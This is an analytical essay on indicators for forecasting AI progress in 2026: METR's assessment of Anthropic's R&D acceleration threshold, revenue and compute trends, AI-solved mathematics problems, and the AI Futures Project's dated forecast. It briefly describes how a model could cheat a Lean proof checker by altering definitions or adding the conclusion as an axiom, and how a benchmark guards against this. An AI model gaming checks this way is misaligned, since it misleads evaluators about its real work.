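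METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but didn't show how close it was to the threshold. Measurements this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97x from 2x, so a safety policy that depends on the difference leaves the company a lot of room to decide whether it has reached the threshold.

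METR published a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as its main assessment. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

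Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material, concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. This conclusion depends partly on how one reads the second condition. METR's estimates satisfy it if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of a doubling, but a speed-up of 1.7x falls short if AI has to account for the whole doubling by itself.

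Anthropic's position changed within days. Cotra reports that the company first said in the filing for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic acknowledges in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company added only that it was evaluating the implications.

### Relying on evidence the public can't see

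METR admits that the redactions force the public to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defends them by saying that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

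The second reason is plausible, since a working method for speeding up research would be valuable to any competitor. But outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction is for safety or for Anthropic's business. Other evaluators could check the evidence confidentially, without revealing it to competitors. Zvi would like Congress to go further and subpoena the full report.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question either. METR notes that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. A second team with the same access might reasonably estimate 1.4x or 2.5x.

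METR also needed Anthropic's consent at every stage, since the company invited it, decided what to show it and could redact the result. Anthropic had more control over a smaller review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

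Anthropic's consent to the assessment does not seem to have softened METR's November findings, which contradict the impression given by Anthropic's public risk report. McCandlish says that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions match his own. Selection is a bigger problem, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to invite assessors. Forecasters therefore can't assume that companies without an assessment are progressing more slowly. METR's findings cover only Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures on its research are self-reported.

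The AECI also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to grade, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Naam, who criticises forecasts based on such tasks, makes little use of Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His criticism and METR's estimate can both be right if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks and more slowly on messy ones.

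METR replies that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. For example, Rodriguez reports METR's point that the rise in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. That is a good reason not to treat the index as an upper bound. But people can often check mathematical answers reliably, so the example is weak evidence about work that depends on judgement.

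McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of the pace of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its scaling policy. He also pointed to a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators who stay could repeat their measurements in six months, which would help to distinguish a one-time jump in progress from a steeper trend.

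## Revenue, adoption and compute as indicators

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a test, but customers who get useless output will soon stop paying. Competition from open-weight models tends to push prices below what the work is worth to buyers, so Todd thinks revenue is more likely to understate a model's usefulness than to overstate it.

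Customers also choose the tasks, so revenue reflects the long, messy jobs that test designers leave out. Because revenue has almost no ceiling, a forecaster can use it to compare the chatbots of 2023 with an AI that does most office work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the World Bank's figure for world output in 2025 as $118 trillion, so an AI company's revenue could reach $1 trillion a year and still equal less than 1% of world output.

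### Anthropic's accounts

Until late 2026, outsiders relied mostly on press reports and company statements for AI companies' revenue. Anthropic then published a prospectus for its share listing. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and set the price at $83 a share the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Auditors must examine the annual accounts in such a prospectus, but they usually don't have to examine figures for part of a year.

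Most of the figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and its follow-up, *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year.

| Period | Revenue | Multiple of a year earlier | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | Annual accounts |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4x | Annual accounts |
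| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9x | Annual accounts |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 14x | Interim accounts |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about 12x | Interim accounts |
| Year to September 2026 | about $35 billion | about 13x | Company total |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | – | Run rate |

Year-over-year comparisons don't show the recent slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Revenue rose 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Over a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 36 and the second by less than five. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, also equivalent to just under fivefold growth a year.

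The September run rate was about twice Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Revenue that grows fivefold a year doubles in about five months, so a forecaster who compares one company's run rate with another's annual revenue can misjudge the gap between them by that much.

OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, The Business Times reports. Until it publishes similar accounts, its revenue figures will be harder to check. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. He found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. These combined figures exclude Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

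A change in market share can also produce that apparent acceleration. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total, or slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's growth since July is closer to OpenAI's, but one weak quarter isn't enough to tell.

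Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, forecasters can also follow their price, which reflects investors' expectations as well as the company's earnings. The price is a noisy guide to capability. After Anthropic disclosed some of its finances, some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), even though its models had not become less capable.

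### The AI Futures revenue anchor

Lifland and colleagues use revenue as one of three ways to date the Automated Coder. They relate the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which excludes suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

revenue = R₀ × 10^((ECI − E₀) ÷ 15)

Here R₀ is today's revenue and E₀ is today's ECI score. The forecasters then guess how much the leading developer will earn when it first has an Automated Coder, solve the formula for the ECI score at that revenue, and use their model to estimate when AI will reach that score.

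Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year. At that pace, the formula, taken literally, implies that revenue grows 8.6-fold a year. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow and use five- to sevenfold a year as their median for the current rate. If revenue grows sixfold a year and ECI rises by their figure of 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue takes about 19 points, instead of the 15 in the formula. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline.

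The next table is only an illustration. It shows how many years revenue would take to reach $1 trillion, a round number that is not the group's estimate for the Automated Coder.

| Starting run rate | Growing 10x a year | 6x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| $81 billion | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |

The starting value matters little here, but going from the fastest growth rate to the slowest roughly doubles the wait. The target matters about as much, yet it has the least evidence behind it of any input. Setting it at $10 trillion would add 1 year at the fastest rate and 2.1 years at the slowest. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), which introduced the group's model, says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

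If data-centre construction slows, or AI starts to speed up research, a revenue forecast based on the ECI instead of the calendar will reflect the resulting change in capability. But the formula's fit to past data is weak evidence that capability causes revenue. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line and revenue has grown roughly exponentially, and any two such series will fit the formula well.

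The slope also depends on the company. For a developer whose revenue grew 3.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's did by Todd's figures, a tenfold rise in revenue would correspond to a gain of about 28 ECI points. The group gives uplift more weight than revenue in its overall forecast because it has a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring.

### Why revenue and capability can diverge

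A reader of AI Futures Project's update pointed out that when several companies have similar models, competition can hold down revenue no matter how capable the models become. Anthropic's third quarter may be a mild example. METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, yet its sales growth slowed sharply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the slowdown to weak reception of several Claude Opus models, concerns about data retention with Claude Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Because a company's sales depend on how its models compare with its rivals', the industry's total revenue should track capability better than any one company's revenue does.

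#### Price

Anthropic mostly charges customers by how much they use its models, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). But using more tokens doesn't always mean getting more done. Suppose a new model costs half as much per token and uses four times as many tokens per attempt, while the success rate rises from 25% to 75%. Someone studying AI prices could then report that the price has halved per token, doubled per attempt, or fallen by a third per completed task.

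Customers care most about the price per completed task. In this example, the developer earns a third less for the same finished work, even though its model is better. Its revenue grows only if customers buy more than 50% more work. Spending and results can be only loosely related. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the harness that scored higher also cost less to run.

The price may also be a tiny fraction of what the work used to cost. Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding tools can do an hour-long programming task for $0.30, while a person would charge $30. If that ratio held for all programming, AI could do all of programmers' work and earn 1% of their former income. Customers might then order far more software, which would raise AI's revenue. But the price gap still counts against the suggestion that AI coding revenue will approach programmers' combined pay as the Automated Coder arrives.

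#### Computing capacity and margins

A company can sell only as much AI as its chips can run. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. Todd doubted this could last, because there was too little computing power and the company could raise prices only so far.

Anthropic's revenue growth can be split into growth in compute spending and growth in revenue per dollar of compute. In 2025 the company spent $7.3 billion on compute and earned $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion and earned $16.3 billion. Scaled to a full year, revenue was 7.1 times the 2025 level, with compute spending up 2.5-fold and revenue per dollar of compute up 2.9-fold.

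Better models can explain part of the second factor, but so can higher prices, heavier use of chips, or a shift of computing power from research to customers. A company that raises its customers' share of computing power from 30% to 60% can double its revenue without improving its models. It can do this only once, but when revenue grows tenfold a year, a doubling equals almost four months of growth. The AI Futures Project concedes that its formula omits both this share and the profit margin on serving customers, and tries to allow for them by choosing a lower growth rate.

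Margins help to show whether a company is growing by selling at a loss. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable gifts, improved from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In the third quarter, spending on short-term compute turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor indicator of how the business performed, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares.

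#### Who the customers are

Another AI Futures Project reader trusts the revenue anchor least of the three, arguing that much of the AI revenue in 2026 comes from companies' trial projects and from computing deals that suppliers finance, so it could keep growing even if capability did not. Anthropic does have close financial ties to its suppliers. Mint reports that some of them have invested in it, and Nolan reports that nearly half of its revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

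If a supplier invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on chips, the supplier's revenue rises. This circular spending is therefore a stronger objection to using the sales of Nvidia or a cloud company as an indicator than to using Anthropic's. The objection would apply to Anthropic's sales if investors' money reached its customers and they spent it on Claude. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so a few such arrangements could matter.

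Trial projects also probably don't explain most of the growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Companies rarely increase their spending that much after a failed trial. Some customers may have moved their spending from a rival, though, which would raise Anthropic's revenue without raising the industry's total.

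Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Mint thinks these probably include AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Removing all of this revenue would barely change a forecast, because at tenfold growth a year, a 7% cut sets the trend back by less than two weeks.

A company close to building an Automated Coder might even choose to sell less. In Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan. Compute used to run such a system internally brings in no revenue, and neither does an unreleased model. Revenue growth could therefore slow just as capability accelerates.

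### Adoption

Adoption figures count how many firms use AI rather than how much they spend. Like a percentage score on a benchmark, an adoption rate levels off even if AI keeps improving. In the year to September, more than half of the companies in the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) and over 30% of those in the Global 2000 (a similar worldwide list) each brought Anthropic at least $100,000. The Fortune 500 share can't double, but spending by the same companies could still grow many times over.

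Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI are even coarser. A firm that gave ten employees a chatbot in 2024 and now hands whole projects to AI agents counts as one user in both years. Firms also need budgets, security checks and training before they adopt AI, so adoption can keep rising for years after a model becomes good enough. Adoption is therefore a poor guide to when a capability will arrive, but a useful one to how fast its economic effects are spreading.

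Counts of large customers partly reflect adoption and partly revenue. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, compared with more than 950 a year earlier. Much of this roughly twelvefold rise could have come from firms that already used Claude, since a customer spending just over $11,000 a year would have crossed the threshold if its spending grew ninefold. Financial Express also reported a more direct measure of broader use, the share of these large customers that used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of Anthropic's applications. That share rose from around 30% in late 2025 to more than 50%.

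### Computing power

A company needs computing power before it can train a model, while revenue and adoption come after the model is ready. Todd suggests watching the rental price of chips, because a chip becomes more valuable as the AI it runs does more valuable work. In the spring of 2026, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour. He estimates that one H100 could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If AI matched a remote worker while chips stayed scarce, he thinks the rent could approach $50 an hour, a typical US office wage.

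Chip rents had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Either more capable AI or a chip shortage would raise rents, so a rise of this size is weak evidence of AI progress. The 25-fold rise in his example would be much harder to explain without a large increase in what AI can do.

#### Training compute and effective compute

The compute used to train a model was long a good guide to its capability, because developers made much of their progress by training larger models on more data. The formula Ho and colleagues fitted to Meta's LLaMA models implies that ten times as much training compute adds about nine ECI points if the algorithms stay the same. Forecasters could therefore use plans for chips and data centres to estimate the capability of future models.

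Effective compute also takes better algorithms into account:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a sixth each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. By the same formula, that adds about 13 ECI points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI observes. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold efficiency gain from the rise in capability itself.

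AI Futures Project acknowledges this circularity. Researchers measure an algorithm's efficiency gain by comparing the training compute that two methods need to reach the same capability, so they need a capability score first. In the group's model, the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, starting from 161 in August 2026. Effective compute therefore adds no separate evidence about how capable AI is today.

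It is more useful for estimating the effect of changing one input. If training compute stopped growing in the example above, effective compute would grow only sixfold a year and the ECI would rise by about 7 points instead of 13. The true slowdown would probably be larger, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

AI Futures Project increasingly doubts that a single figure for training compute determines capability. Developers now put more effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models can use extra computation while they answer. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored far higher at its best reasoning setting than at its lowest. Its training was the same for both results, so a forecaster who knew only Astra's training compute couldn't have predicted the gap.

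Outsiders often don't know how large a closed model's training run was. Todd had to infer from the price whether Claude Mythos Preview came from an unusually large one. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. A higher profit margin or a shortage of chips could also have raised the price.

#### Spending commitments

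Total spending on compute is now easier to see, though it doesn't show how much went into any one model. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on computing capacity and infrastructure as in the same months of 2025. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion more, nearly all of it on compute. Mint, using a slightly higher total, reports that about half is due by the end of 2030.

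These contracts allow a rough forecast. If the fourth quarter of 2026 resembles the third, Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on compute this year. To spend $450 billion over the following four years, its spending would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year, far less than it has grown recently. If computing power also became 30% cheaper every year, as it used to, Anthropic's computing capacity would grow about 2.3-fold a year.

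The company will probably sign more contracts, as Zvi expects, so actual growth could be faster. It can also spend the money it raised by selling new shares. At $83 each, they were worth about $79 billion before fees, more than twice the company's revenue over the previous year. But the contracts don't guarantee that the chips will arrive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that without it they may deliver late, charge more or deliver less.

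## Research results as an indicator

A solved research problem is more direct evidence of capability than sales or spending on chips. If nobody has solved a problem before, no complete answer can be in a model's training data, so memorisation can't explain a correct solution. In 2026 AI systems produced hundreds of such solutions, nearly all in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

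### Checking a proof by computer

Checking a long proof can take experts months. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. The writer states a theorem and its proof in code, and a core program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

A model could try to cheat by changing a definition or adding the conclusion as an axiom. FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 unsolved problems from Adamczewski and Bloom, uses a second program to guard against this. The program compares the submission with a trusted copy of the problem, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

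Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from an earlier project, in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One problem refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

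Requiring a Lean proof can also make AI look worse at mathematics than it is. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting problems, where a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of the five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. Astra solved two problems, and no other model solved any.

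Two successes in 68 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 10%, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI's further attempts with Astra, which used larger budgets and varied the setup, make chance a less likely explanation.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
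| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried. On 56 of the 63 problems it never solved, it failed all 172 attempts it completed. It was therefore almost certain to solve a few problems and had almost no chance on most, so its average success rate of 3% describes hardly any of them.

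The number of solutions also depends on the budget. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the total from two problems to five. Even the official score depends on the spending limit per problem. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the run at prices that were too low, and Astra could spend about $550 per problem. Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it was over the limit. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored three.

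All five solutions passed the Lean check, but mathematicians have only begun to work out which ideas in them are new.

According to Epoch AI's running list, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so the rise from 3% to 25% in two months is less remarkable than it would be for a single model under fixed conditions. It still shows that important open problems were being solved quickly, since Bloom thought that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September.

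### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced the release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

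The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written math papers have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Experts are likely to take a long time to check those. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if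 a stranger had emailed them to him. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Even where Lean code exists, someone has to compare it with the written paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper are therefore reading an argument that Lean hasn't verified.

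On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Because outsiders can't check the proof, a forecaster shouldn't count this result yet.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the best-known open problem in mathematics. He released only Lean code because the machine-written draft of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

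Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after it was announced, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98% or 99%, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so the listing doesn't indicate doubt about the proof.

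So the proof is very probably correct, although people don't yet understand all of it. Alpöge admits he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should help people understand the proof.

The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, but few other users could have supplied his part. The announcement also omits the version of Claude he used, so a forecaster can't place the result on a timeline of models.

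### Research without a proof checker

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so evaluators depend on expert judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, METR found the same weakness in November, when its researchers judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

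It can also be hard to tell how much of a discovery came from the AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Laboratory experiments can show whether the enzymes work, but not who had the idea. To determine that, evaluators would need a record of everything people told the model.

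The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires "research taste", the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether AI can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what a key intermediate result should be than to prove it.

Research taste is hard to test because someone has to decide which choice was better, as in Anthropic's comparison of research steps chosen by models and by people. An evaluator could instead ask a model to predict the results of completed but unpublished experiments. Each question would have a clear right answer, but the test would cover only experiments that people already thought worth running.

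OpenAI's October release may contain some evidence of taste. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model may have posed thousands of dull questions for every good one.

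### Why a list of successes makes a poor trend

A forecaster might count the open problems that AI solves each month and extend the line. But that count has three parts:

published successes = problems tried × success rate × share of successes published

The success rate is a better indicator of what a model can do than the number of successes, which also depends on how many problems are tried. If a company solves 2% of 500 problems one year and 2% of 5,000 the next, its successes rise from 10 to 100 without any change in the model.

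In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged that it had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. In October it did give a total, which was 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 families by that total gives about 9%, but this isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough. It also hasn't listed the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 were.

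#### Spending and human help

OpenAI's three-hour figure covers only the successes. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it spent 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per published family. Some of the most prominent results, including one about the Riemann zeta function, also didn't follow the standard procedure.

A company that spends more on research can try each problem more times, which can raise its count of solved problems even if its model is no more capable. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one out of three attempts. At that rate, five attempts give an 87% chance of solving a problem at least once.

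People can also steer a model towards the answer. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI attributes most of its October results to a single prompt given to a single agent. But the company hasn't published the prompts or released the model, so nobody outside it can repeat the experiment.

#### Difficulty and novelty

Counting solved problems gives each one the same weight. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques, while a few, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and the subject of many papers. Fame isn't a reliable measure of difficulty either, because a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Experts' predictions are little help. Only a month before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested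 that people and AI might together prove the Riemann Hypothesis by 2050.

The number of open problems that AI solves can also understate progress. AI will tend to solve the easier problems first, so if the number held steady while the remaining problems became fewer and harder, the models would be improving.

Using open problems doesn't completely rule out contamination. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had initially claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Recombining published ideas is a normal part of research, but a proof that was nearly complete in the literature is weaker evidence of ability than one developed from scratch.

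#### Mathematics and other fields

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can easily test its proofs in Lean, fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. A biologist may wait weeks for an experiment, and an AI researcher needs scarce computing power to find out whether an idea improves a large model. The mathematical results show that AI can do original work when the work is easy to check, but the pace of progress in mathematics is a poor estimate of the pace in other fields.

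### Problem sets, budgets and failures

Several projects choose their problems before anyone knows which ones AI will solve. First Proof uses problems that its contributors had encountered and solved in their own research but not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round and published every attempt in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI concluded that at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts rejected one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

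In the second round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees graded the proofs without knowing their source. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The problems were new and this figure combines the best results of four systems, so the increase from five to seven isn't a trend.

Mathematicians helped Epoch AI sort the problems in its FrontierMath: Open Problems set into tiers by importance. At the set's launch in July 2026, each model got four runs per problem and up to a million tokens of output per run, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Under a dollar limit such as $300, a model can do more work when prices fall, so its score can rise without any improvement in its reasoning. A dollar limit therefore suits a forecaster who wants to know what research will cost, while a token limit is better for tracking the model itself.

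The highest possible score on open problems is often unknown. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the kind the benchmark asks for. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this because a model can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture.

As solutions are published, a fixed set has fewer problems left for testing later models. Once those models have trained on the 17 solutions known by October, Adamczewski and Bloom can exclude those problems and compare all models on the other 51. But the 17 include both benchmark problems that Astra solved, so it scores zero on the rest. A future model that solved five of the 51 would clearly be better, but a forecaster couldn't calculate a growth rate from zero to five.

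OpenAI could provide a much larger set by publishing all 4,000 of its problems and the computing power it spent on each. Sutherland has already asked the company to publish the ones its model couldn't solve. Other researchers could then give later models the same computing power and count how many of those problems they solve.

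## Combining indicators into a dated forecast

A forecaster who doesn't fully trust any one indicator can derive a date from each and then combine the dates. The AI Futures Project published a detailed forecast of this kind in August 2026. Three months later, it revised its predicted dates to be much sooner.

### The August 2026 model

AI Futures Project estimates the date of the Automated Coder (AC) separately from time horizon, uplift and revenue. For time horizon and revenue, the steps are the same:

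1. The forecaster guesses what the time horizon, or the leading developer's annual revenue, will be when AC arrives.
2. The model converts that value into a level of effective compute, or equivalently an ECI score.
3. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, including the help that AI gives to research, and finds the date when it reaches that level.

Uplift needs no such conversion, because the model already has a formula for how much AI speeds up coding at each level of capability. The forecaster enters today's uplift and the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. The model uses these to calculate how capable AI must be to do every coding task, and when it will reach that level.

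Each forecaster then weights the three methods, and the model averages their probabilities using those weights. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift 50% and the other two methods 25% each. If uplift implies a 60% chance of AC by the end of 2028 and the others each imply 40%, the combined chance is 50% (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 40).

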